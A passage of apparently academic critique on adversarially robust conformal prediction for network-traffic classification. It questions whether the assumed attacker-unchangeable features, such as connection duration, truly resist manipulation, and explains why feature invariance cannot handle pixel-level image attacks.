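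When the model used only the last set of features, none of the 180 attack attempts changed a single character of its input. Accuracy fell by 7 to 14 percentage points, and prediction sets on clean traffic contained 1.10 to 1.44 labels on average.

The 180 failed attacks are weaker evidence than they seem. The simulated attacker could change only the features on Li's list and those computed from them, so the result confirms little more than that the search had found the dependent features. Whether the list is right depends on what attackers can change in real networks. The guarantee assumes they cannot change the five remaining features. One of these is the duration of the connection, although Li elsewhere gives durations as an example of what attackers can influence. If an attacker can prolong a connection by pausing between packets, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds.

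The approach cannot replace score bounds for the image attacks in the VRCP experiments, where the attacker may change every pixel slightly. If φ had to stay the same under every change of size ε, it would also stay the same under any sequence of such changes. Enough small changes can turn any image into any other, so φ would be identical for all images and could not help to classify them.
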